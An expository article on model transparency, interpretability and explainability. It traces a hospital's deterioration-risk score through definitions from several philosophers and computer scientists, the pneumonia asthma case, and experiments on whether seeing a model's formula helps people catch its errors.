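# Transparency and interpretability of models: tracing how a result was produced

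## Models, their users and the idea of tracing a result

Transparency is the degree to which a given person can trace how a model produces its results. A model is a rule that turns inputs into a result, such as a prediction. A person may write the rule, or a computer may derive it from data. Tracing a result means following the steps the model took from a particular input to that result and seeing why those steps produced it. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers of science all study transparency, largely because many models in use today take more steps than anyone could work through.

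Suppose a hospital has bought software that warns staff when patients are getting worse. A 72-year-old man comes onto the ward in the evening, and by midnight the screen shows a 32% risk that he will need intensive care within a day. The doctor on duty, who has just examined him and would have guessed a lower risk, asks where the number came from.

The case is invented but ordinary. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 70% of US hospitals use AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Among hospitals with predictive models of any kind, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records, 68% had models from other outside companies, and 55% had models they developed themselves. So a doctor who asks this question is often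 asking about a model made outside the hospital.

### The rule and its training

The inputs to the hospital's model are facts about the patient, such as age, pulse and blood pressure. The outcome is the event it predicts, here a move to intensive care. Different fields use different words for inputs. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, lists "predictor", "input", "feature" and "covariate" as names for the same thing.

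A toy version of the rule starts from zero and adds 0.5 percentage points for every year of age over 50, 0.3 for every heartbeat per minute over 80, and 0.6 for every unit of systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) below 120. The patient is 72, his pulse is 110 and his pressure is 100, so the rule gives 11 + 9 + 12 = 32%. The rule's parameters are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Few real models are this simple, and some have millions of parameters or more.

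A person chooses the parameters of a hand-written rule. In machine learning, according to Beisbart and Räz (2022) in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators specify how the model learns, and the predictions result from that learning. The builder collects training data, which for the hospital's model means records of earlier patients and their outcomes. The computer predicts each patient's outcome from some starting parameters, compares the predictions with the real outcomes, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats these steps, and the final values are the learned parameters.

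A low error on the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on new patients. A flexible enough model can fit chance patterns in one set of records and then do badly on others, a problem called overfitting. To guard against it, builders test the model on held-out data, which comes from patients whose records were not used in training. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians and researchers, describes a common split of about 70% of the data for training, 20% for choosing the model's settings and 10% for the final test.

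### Predictive power

Predictive power is how well a model predicts cases that its builder did not use to build it. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not.

Suppose the test data contain only four patients. Ana and Ben needed intensive care, and the model had put their risks at 80% and 30%. Carl and Dora did not, and the model had put theirs at 40% and 10%. Pairing each patient who needed intensive care with each who did not gives four pairs to check.

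| Needed intensive care | Did not need it | Order right? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 80% | Carl, 40% | Yes |
| Ana, 80% | Dora, 10% | Yes |
| Ben, 30% | Carl, 40% | No |
| Ben, 30% | Dora, 10% | Yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A model that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every pair correctly gets 1. The calculation is the same on real data, but with more pairs. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test covered 894 women, 434 with malignant tumours and 460 without, which gives almost 200,000 pairs, and the AUC was 0.91.

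The AUC depends only on the order of the risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, yet even a woman at extreme risk would fall far below the 10% at which doctors often recommend the more extensive operation. They conclude that no AUC value is enough to label a model useful. One also has to know whether the stated risks match how often the event happens, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

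A model can look better than it is when it is tested on the data used to build it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with the records of 20,207 patients from a trial in injured people. They built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten that had nothing to do with the outcome. With all the records, the AUC was 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each one on the same records, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. They are also unenthusiastic about simply splitting the data into training and test sets, at least for the modest datasets common in medicine, because it leaves too few patients for both building and testing the model. They prefer to build the model on all the patients and estimate its performance by repeatedly building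 a temporary model on, say, nine tenths of them and testing it on the remaining tenth, using a different tenth each time. They expect performance to vary between hospitals and over time, so the AUC a supplier reports may not hold where the model is used.

Even a reliable AUC would not answer the doctor's question about the 32%, because it measures how well the model ranks patients in general.

### Three things one could trace

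Her question is ambiguous. She might be asking how the builder trained the model, how the finished model behaves across all possible inputs, or how it reached this one result. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

Suppose the supplier sends a full account of the training, including which hospitals the records came from, how many patients there were, and what procedure adjusted the parameters. The doctor can judge whether those patients resembled hers. But she cannot learn from the account that the parameter for blood pressure ended up at 0.6, let alone that blood pressure contributed 12 points tonight. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the learning produces. A person can understand the first without understanding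 the second.

If the screen instead shows the sum 11 + 9 + 12, the doctor has a trace of one result. The doctor sees that blood pressure added the most, remembers that the cuff was loose, and takes the reading again. But the doctor cannot tell from the sum what the model would do with a patient of 30. It might add nothing for age, or it might subtract ten points for the twenty years below 50; both rules give the same 32% for a man of 72. The doctor also cannot tell why the training produced 0.6. Creel gives the extreme example of an input to an otherwise baffling program that fails at once and produces an error message. Anyone can trace that result, but nobody would call the program transparent because of it.

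In the remaining case, a researcher runs thousands of made-up patients through the software and charts the results. From the chart, the doctor learns that the predicted risk rises with age and pulse, falls as blood pressure rises, and perhaps changes oddly among very old patients. She still doesn't know how the model produces these results. A giant table storing a risk for every combination of age, pulse and pressure would give the same results as the toy rule, so no chart of results could show which of the two the software uses. The chart also wouldn't show whose records the model was trained on.

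These gaps are easy to close for a rule as short as the toy one, because anyone who has the whole formula can work out each result by hand. They are much harder to close when the formula is long. Creel divides the subject differently, into the algorithm, the code that carries it out, and a particular run of that code on particular data, but similarly concludes that a person can know any one of the three without knowing the others.

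### Transparent to whom

The doctor is only one of the people with a stake in the 32%. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable until one has said to whom, and they sort people by their role. A medical system much like the hospital's is among their examples. Adapted to this case, the roles look like this:

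- The builders are the engineers who gathered the data and trained the model. They want to understand it well enough to improve it.
- The supplier is the company they work for. It owns the model and decides what outsiders may see.
- The user is the doctor, who has to decide something tonight.
- An outside checker, such as a regulator or an auditor, examines the model without having built it or relying on it for care.
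- The person affected is the patient, who may want to know the reason for a decision, or to challenge it.

The boundaries between these groups are not always clear. Tomsett and colleagues could not quite agree whether the doctor or the patient makes the final decision in their medical case, because the doctor chooses what to recommend but the patient can refuse it. They also count the earlier patients whose records became training data as a group.

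The same model can be transparent to one of these people and opaque to another. An engineer with the code and the parameters might work out in an afternoon how the model produced the 32%. The auditor has the skill to do the same but no access. The doctor might get access but be unable to read what she is given, and the patient has to rely on what the doctor can tell him. They also need to know different things. Beisbart and Räz cite the philosopher Carlos Zednik, who holds that a builder typically asks how the inputs become an output, while a person affected by the output is more likely to ask why.

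Opacity is a lack of transparency for a particular person and purpose. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, accept that a system can be transparent to an expert and opaque to a layperson, but they add that some systems are harder for anyone to understand. For example, a deep neural network (a model that passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations) is harder to understand than a list of hand-written rules. A model is opaque when its users cannot trace its results in practice. Such a model is commonly called a "black box" because users see only what goes in and what comes out.

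### Withheld and unmanageable information

The doctor can end up without an answer in two main ways. In the first, someone withholds the information. The supplier may regard the formula as a trade secret, or fear that people will game the system once they know how it works. Mann and colleagues also mention less respectable motives, such as hiding faults or escaping regulation, and some harmless ones, such as keeping clutter out of the user's interface.

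In the second case, all the information is available, but nobody can understand it. Suppose the supplier hands over everything, and the model performs a million multiplications for each patient. Checking them at one per second, day and night, would take the doctor more than eleven days. She would then know that the arithmetic was correct, but not why the model rated this man as high risk. Beisbart and Räz describe scientists in the same position with deep neural networks. These scientists may have every parameter and still be unable to connect the activity inside the network with features that a person would recognise in the data.

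Many cases fall in between. A statistician may be able to use a file that means nothing to the doctor. Knowledge can also be lost over time. Many businesses still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, while the people who can read it are retiring. Mann and colleagues count eight sources of opacity and suggest checking first whether anyone is concealing the system, then whether the relevant experts can understand it. If they can, the layperson probably lacks skills, knowledge or tools. If they cannot, the cause is probably the system's complexity, the unfamiliar form in which it stores information, or the fact that no single expert understands all of it.

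The order matters in practice for the hospital because the remedies differ. A contract or a law can compel disclosure, which means handing over information about a model whether or not the recipient can understand it. Disclosure ends secrecy, but a calculation with a million multiplications remains just as complex, so a hospital that fights for a year to see the formula may then be unable to understand it.

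The doctor's question raises several larger ones. Do transparency, interpretability and explainability refer to one ability or several? What does a scientist gain from a result that someone can trace, and is it ever reasonable to trust one that nobody has traced? Are decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no tests, really as much easier to follow than neural networks as they look? Does a hospital that insists on a traceable model have to accept worse predictions? If it settles for an opaque one, how much can its doctors learn from an explanation that a separate program computes afterwards? And what can the hospital find out for itself about a model that someone else built?

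## Whether transparency, interpretability and explainability mean the same thing

Many researchers use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey on models of brain scans, notes that many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, that others distinguish them, and that the field has no formal definition of either word. Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat these two as the same, because both are about how well a person understands a model.

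The hospital may have to put one of these words into a contract, and the choice matters unless they are synonyms. If their meanings differ, the supplier could provide the "explainable" model it promised and still leave the doctor unable to trace how the model produced the 32%.

The three words can have separate meanings. Transparency still refers to tracing how a result was produced. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what a model does from the model itself. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a person reasons for the model's results, whether those reasons come from the model itself or from an added method. These definitions do not settle the matter, since the three properties might still always occur together.

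### The case for a single property

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean the same thing. He borrows a definition of both as the degree to which an observer can understand what caused a model's decision. He does not include transparency in this equivalence. He also distinguishes the two terms from "explanation", which is only one way to bring about understanding. Another is to build a system whose decisions are easier to follow.

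*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) examined how machine learning papers use the word "interpretability". Some use it to mean that people can understand how a model works, and call such models "transparent". Anyone who accepts this usage and also equates interpretability with explainability will conclude that all three words name one property.

"Interpretability" means something different in each equation. In the papers Lipton describes, it requires people to understand how the model works. Under Miller's definition, they only have to understand the cause of a decision, which someone may simply tell them. For example, a customer can learn why a bank refused her loan without learning how the bank assesses everyone else. Miller warns that showing someone a chain of causes is not the same as explaining, because lay users often cannot make sense of the chain.

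He also sets aside justification, which means giving reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. For example, saying that a man with such low blood pressure deserves a second look would justify the hospital's alert even if the model had ignored his blood pressure.

### Authors who keep the words apart

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) distinguishes interpretable models from explained black boxes. An interpretable model is designed for people to understand, whereas explaining a black box means adding an account afterwards to a model that nobody understands. She thinks explaining black boxes could do catastrophic harm in fields such as health care and criminal justice.

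*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines interpretable models as ones built under constraints, which is broad enough to include most of applied Bayesian statistics. It also repeats Rudin's proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. This rule would have no effect if "interpretable" and "explainable" meant the same thing, because a supplier could make any black box "interpretable" by attaching an explanation to it, without changing the model.

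Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, define all three words for use in the natural sciences. A method is transparent if its designer can describe and give reasons for the processes that set the parameters and produce the results. Interpretability means presenting some of the finished model's properties in terms a human understands, which may be done with a simpler model that approximates the original. Explainability also requires knowledge of the subject and a purpose, so they doubt that an algorithm alone can usually achieve it. A list of influential measurements becomes an explanation of the 32% only when somebody who knows medicine connects it to the doctor's question.

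Roscher and colleagues describe their view of transparency as close to Lipton's, but the same network can be transparent under one view and not the other. They count a neural network as transparent in its structure because someone can write the whole relation between its inputs and outputs as mathematics. Lipton's strictest definition requires that a person be able to work through that mathematics in a reasonable time, which nobody can do for a large network.

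The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the terms differently again in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency concerns what happened in a system and depends on how much information about it people can get, which makes it close to disclosure. Explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why, including what the output means to the user in context. NIST treats context as part of interpretability, while Roscher and colleagues treat it as part of explainability, so people using different definitions could agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about which term applies to it.

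In *What is Interpretability?*, the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) distinguish explainability from interpretability in a way that makes almost any model explainable. They start from standard philosophical accounts of explanation. In one, a person explains an event by deducing it from a general law and some facts. If she replaces the law with a hundred narrower laws that together imply it, her deduction is much harder to follow but still valid, so it is still an explanation. They conclude that complexity makes a neural network less understandable but not less explainable. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

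Beisbart and Räz find this distinction stipulative. Computer scientists work hard on explainability, which would be odd if every network already had it, and they usually start with a model they don't understand rather than an explanation they want to simplify. Beisbart and Räz seem right about usage. But Erasmus and colleagues have a point, since a complete account of a calculation can exist and help nobody, as with the doctor who receives a million multiplications.

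### What counts as seeing into a model

Philosophers were studying opacity before the current wave of machine learning, mostly in computer simulations. Creel quotes Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the elements that bear on what the person can know from it. Because the definition is relative to a time as well as a person, a program can become opaque to an engineer who wrote it and later forgets how it works.

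Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once or, as he also puts it, can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacities are limited enough that people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. He therefore argues that no type of model is interpretable in itself, since a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

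A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a test in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable. Lipton advises caution even when a parameter looks intuitive, because the apparent link between flu risk and vaccination, for instance, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

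Algorithmic transparency is about the learning procedure. For linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed number and add up the products, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no comparable guarantee. He distinguishes all three kinds of transparency from post-hoc interpretability, which covers what people can learn from a finished model without finding out how it works.

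Lipton drew these distinctions to clear up confusion, but later authors have changed them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad survey, nests the three, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can work through a two-line formula whose inputs are named V17 and V22 without knowing what V17 measures. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also adopts his three terms, but it defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the path from input to output, whereas Lipton used the term for the training.

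Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including its hardware and data.

Her examples of having one kind without another come from science. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey understood the algorithm well, but they discovered coding errors that their field had not known about when they ran the same mathematical model through two standard software packages and compared the results. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data, and a scientist could read every line of the code without finding the fault.

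### Why one traced path is not enough

Humphreys once suggested that a program too fast to follow would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that speed is not the obstacle, because checking every step of a long program might take more than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

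Lipton requires that a person be able to step through the model in a reasonable time, which answers the objection that checking could take a lifetime. Creel's remaining objection applies to him as much as to Humphreys: a person who steps from one input to one output has made only that path transparent, and may know nothing about the rest of the model. If tracing one path were enough to make the whole model transparent, a model's transparency would depend on how simple its simplest path happened to be.

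Requiring that the person be able to follow every possible path would come closer, Creel thinks, but the person would first need a map of the program's parts and how they relate. This map is what makes the system transparent to her. The possible inputs are endless, so nobody can go through them all, and without the map she couldn't know that she had covered every path.

The objection matters more for some models than for others. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, points out that in a linear model the same change in an input changes the output by the same amount everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. In a decision tree, someone who knows the behaviour in one region can't infer the behaviour elsewhere. The objection is also a little unfair to Lipton, because contemplating the entire model, as he puts it, already requires considering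 more than one path. Creel grants that Lipton's wording is ambiguous. Lipton also noticed that the number of tests in a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it, and therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes.

### Four test cases

Four models that the hospital might use show where the accounts differ. In each case, the hospital's statistician, who can read a formula, has a free afternoon to try to understand the model.

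- A supplier publishes a decision tree with five leaves, the endpoints where the tree gives its risks. The tree has four yes-or-no tests in all, on familiar measurements such as pulse and blood pressure.
- A supplier publishes a decision tree with 50,000 leaves, which has 49,999 tests. If the tree is evenly balanced, no patient needs more than 16 of them, so she can trace any one result in a few minutes. Reading all the tests at ten seconds each would take her about 139 hours. If she traced a thousand patients instead, she would reach at most 2% of the leaves.
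- A supplier uses a scorecard of six lines, such as two points for age over 70 and three for a systolic pressure under 100, and keeps it secret. The supplier's engineers can work out a patient's score in their heads.
- A supplier provides a large neural network. Beside each risk, a separate program displays the measurements that seem to have influenced it most.

The table applies the authors' definitions to cases they did not discuss exactly, so some entries are debatable. The top row uses the separate definitions from the start of the section.

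| Account | Five-leaf tree, published | 50,000-leaf tree, published | Six-line scorecard, secret | Large network, explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate definitions | Transparent, interpretable and explainable | Each result explainable; the whole neither transparent nor interpretable | None of the three, unless the supplier gives reasons | Explainable only |
| Miller | Interpretable, and so explainable | The same, one decision at a time | Neither | Both, if the explanation conveys the real cause |
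| Humphreys | Transparent | One result transparent, the whole opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Lipton | Simulatable and decomposable | Decomposable; simulatable only along one path | Simulatable only by those who have it | Post-hoc interpretability only |
| Creel | Functional and structural transparency | Single paths known, which is not enough | Not covered | Some functional transparency, for one result |
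| Rudin | Interpretable | Not interpretable in practice | Interpretable in form, a black box to outsiders | An explained black box |
| Roscher and colleagues | Transparent and interpretable; explainable with medical knowledge | Transparent; interpretable through a simpler summary | Transparent to its designer | Transparent in structure and interpretable; explainable with medical knowledge |
| NIST | All three, if users know what the risks mean | Transparent; explainable one result at a time | Not transparent | Explainable if the explanation is sound; transparent only as far as disclosure goes |

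The accounts disagree most about the network. Roscher and colleagues' definitions give it nearly the same description as the five-leaf tree, though they would allow for differences of degree. Rudin considers the two models opposites. Creel objects to single paths but is more accepting of added explanations. When a method fits a simple formula to an opaque model's behaviour around one case, she counts the outcome as a form of functional transparency, while admitting that the original model never uses such a formula. Lipton classifies the same method as post-hoc interpretability, which falls outside transparency.

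The scorecard raises the issue of secrecy, which Creel sets aside at the start of her paper because she is interested in the opacity that troubles even skilled people with full access. If the supplier published the card, the statistician would understand it within a minute, with no change to the model. Publishing the network's parameters would help her much less. An account based only on a model's form, or only on who has access to it, would not capture this difference.

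A five-leaf decision tree is transparent, interpretable and explainable by every account, which may be why the words seem interchangeable. When a model is small, its inputs are familiar and the person using it can inspect it, tracing a result is nearly the same as understanding the model or finding reasons for what it did, so the three words are equivalent in practice. They are also loosely equivalent for any model, because all three concern somebody's understanding, and that is close enough for naming a research field or a conference.

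Transparency, interpretability and explainability do not mean the same thing. A statistician can get reasons for each result from a large decision tree without understanding the tree as a whole, and she can have reasons for a neural network's results without being able to trace how any of them was produced. But someone who can trace any of a model's results, and see why the steps led there, also understands the model and has reasons for its results.

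Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition. The hospital could do this by writing tests into the contract instead of words like "interpretable". It might require that a nurse with the published model and a pencil can reproduce any patient's risk within five minutes. The 50,000-leaf tree would pass, so the hospital would need a further test, such as whether a doctor can predict which way the risk will move if a patient's pulse rises. The large tree would probably fail that test, and the scorecard would pass both once the supplier published it.

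### Whether interpretability is the problem to solve

The philosopher Krishnan doubts that better definitions are worth the effort. In 2020 she argued that "interpretability" and related terms have no clear meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property captures them. She also argued that people want interpretability as a means to other aims, which Beisbart and Räz list as justifying the use of a model, dealing with bias and discrimination, and combining the model's output with human judgement. Each of these aims can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and she thinks people should pursue them directly. If they treat opacity as the problem, they will look only for ways to reduce it and overlook other solutions.

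Cases that support her are easy to find. Suppose the hospital suspects that the model underestimates women's risks. It can compare the predicted risks with the actual outcomes for several thousand women and several thousand men. The comparison would reveal any bias without anyone having to trace an individual result.

Räz responds to the criticism that interpretability has no clear meaning by examining models that nearly everyone considers interpretable. He considers only whether people can understand the function a trained model computes, leaving aside how training produced that function and whether it is true to the world. Even within this narrow scope, he finds that different models are interpretable for different reasons. People understand a linear model through the form of its equation, in which each input has a fixed weight, and a small decision tree through how it divides the possible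 inputs into regions. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give the same output for every input.

He then looks at two more flexible types of model, additive models and MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines). Additive models replace each constant contribution with a curve that one can plot separately. MARS joins straight pieces together and allows some inputs to interact. From the four types, he identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. MARS allows some interactions, which additive models forbid, but its pieces are simpler than the curves an additive model permits, so no single scale of interpretability ranks the two.

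Räz does not think this variety makes the concept ill-defined. He compares it with proof in mathematics, where different theorems need different methods and no recipe covers them all, but mathematicians can tell whether a given proof works. Similarly, one can state clearly what a person understands about a linear model and, separately, what she understands about a small decision tree. This is a good answer to the complaint that the word means nothing, but it is weaker for neural networks, which he places at the difficult end of all four scales. The tools that work on simple models do not carry over to neural networks in any straightforward way.

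Beisbart and Räz respond to the other half of the argument, that interpretability is only a means. They suggest that it might be valuable in itself, but concede that the obvious argument for this is incomplete. Scientists seek to understand things worth studying, and not every model is worth studying. Their better reply is that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money, which is sensible to want even though everything it buys can be described without mentioning it. Erasmus and colleagues add that even if Krishnan is right about the other solutions, it does not follow that people should stop trying to define the word.

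The comparison with money is most convincing where nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. The hospital could test for a bias against women because someone had thought of it. No one had planned a test for the loose cuff. The doctor remembered it when she saw the sum, and comparing predictions with outcomes across thousands of patients would not have revealed it.

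## What science gains when a result can be traced

The loose cuff is a small instance of a general argument for transparency in science. Scientists use models to find out what is true, and models sometimes give false results. If tracing helps people find the false ones, transparency is useful to science whether or not anyone values it for its own sake. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's results can be wrong in ways that its accuracy on test data does not reveal.
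2. Tracing how the model produced its results exposes some of these errors.
3. The builders of a model miss some of its errors, so science relies on other people to find them.
4. Science is therefore more likely to reach the truth when people, including people who did not build the model, can trace its results.

Tracing can help scientists even if it misses some errors and there are other ways to find the rest. Creel, who defends a version of the argument, is mainly concerned with artifacts, her term for results or behaviour that a system's designers did not expect or want. She points out that scientists can often check a computation only by doing more computation.

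### Errors that test accuracy hides

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. Another model in the project was less accurate than the networks but consisted of rules that a person could read. One of these rules assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

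Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule fitted the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who needed to stay.

Testing the model on held-out records would not have revealed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care and done well, so the rule made predictions about them more accurate. To expose the rule by testing, someone would have had to send asthmatic patients home and count the deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

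The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, in which case a network would recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single number.

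Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues studied another set of the project's records, covering 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They built additive models, which give each input its own curve. One version also included ten pairs of inputs, each viewable as a coloured map. They compared the additive models with other models on 4,352 held-out patients.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
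| Random forests (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a sum of many simple models, built one after another) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so they would not be near the bottom of this table. A hospital could not learn from these figures that a model treats asthma as protective. The best additive model also treated asthma as protective, but anyone who looked at its plot for asthma could see this.

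The plots also showed that patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain had lower predicted risks, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when they checked the data, no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records contained a zero whenever staff had not measured a patient's heart rate or had assumed it was normal.

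In one respect the case is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody found the asthma pattern by looking inside the neural networks. The researchers only inferred it from a different model. Reading the rule was also not enough to spot the error, since someone had to know that asthma is dangerous. An equally false rule about sodium levels might not have seemed odd to anyone.

Researchers can discover some of a model's failures by testing it under a wider range of conditions, without tracing how it produced its results. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss a neural network that replaces part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on its test data but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees Celsius warmer than in training.

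In other cases there are no held-out answers to test against. The Dark Energy Survey maps galaxies across a large part of the sky, and cosmologists use the map to work out, among other things, how much matter the universe contains. They calculate what the map should look like for different amounts of matter and see which amount fits best, but they can't look up the right amount to check the result.

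Krause, Eifler and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, wrote two separate programs to do the same calculation from the same equations. One, CosmoSIS, uses a standard cosmology package called CAMB, and the other, CosmoLike, uses a rival package called CLASS. The researchers compared the programs' final results and intermediate outputs, such as the distances to galaxies, varying one of the 27 parameters at a time. The first few rounds of comparison uncovered coding errors. Later rounds dealt with finer details, such as how accurately each program computed its integrals, until the remaining disagreement was far smaller than the survey's measurement uncertainty.

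Creel presents the errors as faults in CLASS and CAMB, but Krause and colleagues compared whole programs and do not say that the errors were in those packages. The mistakes may have been in the code around them. The case is therefore poor evidence that errors survive for years in software a whole field relies on, but better evidence that looking at intermediate steps helps. If two final results differ, at least one is wrong, and if the difference first appears in the distances, researchers also know where to look.

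Even this comparison would not reveal an error in the published formula for how matter clusters on small scales, because both packages use that formula and the error would affect them equally.

### Whether people notice errors they could see

The researchers who found the asthma rule were looking for problems. Someone who uses a model in daily work might see the same information and miss the error, or even be more likely to miss it.

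In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, a simple formula with either two inputs or eight. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

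The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups with a model and about 250 with no model. After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model judged twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were strange. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model priced both far too high.

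Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. This was a missed opportunity, because the model was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, participants with no model made the best estimates.

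The other three experiments explored why.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Nothing (original version) | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to match typical US prices | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for estimates before introducing the model | No clear difference |
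| 4 | 800 | Showed half the participants a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The later experiments fit this explanation, since seeing the formula did not make people do worse if they had already thought about the apartment or had read a warning about its bathrooms.

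This is a problem for the hospital. The doctor who saw the sum 11 + 9 + 12 remembered the loose cuff, but another doctor might have focused so much on the sum that she forgot it. The third experiment suggests a simple precaution: having doctors write down their own estimate before they look at the screen.

Still, the experiments do not refute the claim that tracing exposes errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the formula that the model would overprice apartments with extra bathrooms, and they used this knowledge to design the test, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The formula therefore helped the researchers, who studied the model in advance, even though it hindered participants who used it one apartment at a time. The participants were also laypeople working with one model on one task, and the researchers acknowledge that doctors or data scientists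 might behave differently.

More recent studies give little reason to expect that transparency alone will help users catch errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested two forms of transparency in a system that combines several kinds of data. Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but not significantly more likely to override incorrect advice, and neither form of transparency improved their ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more convincing people found a language model's explanation, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers.

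Some results are more encouraging. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw a model's workings had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for people who did not. If seeing the workings made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), people who received explanations of a flawed model made more accurate predictions than the model itself. They also identified its weak areas about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. But both groups received explanations, so the study did not measure how well people would have done without them.

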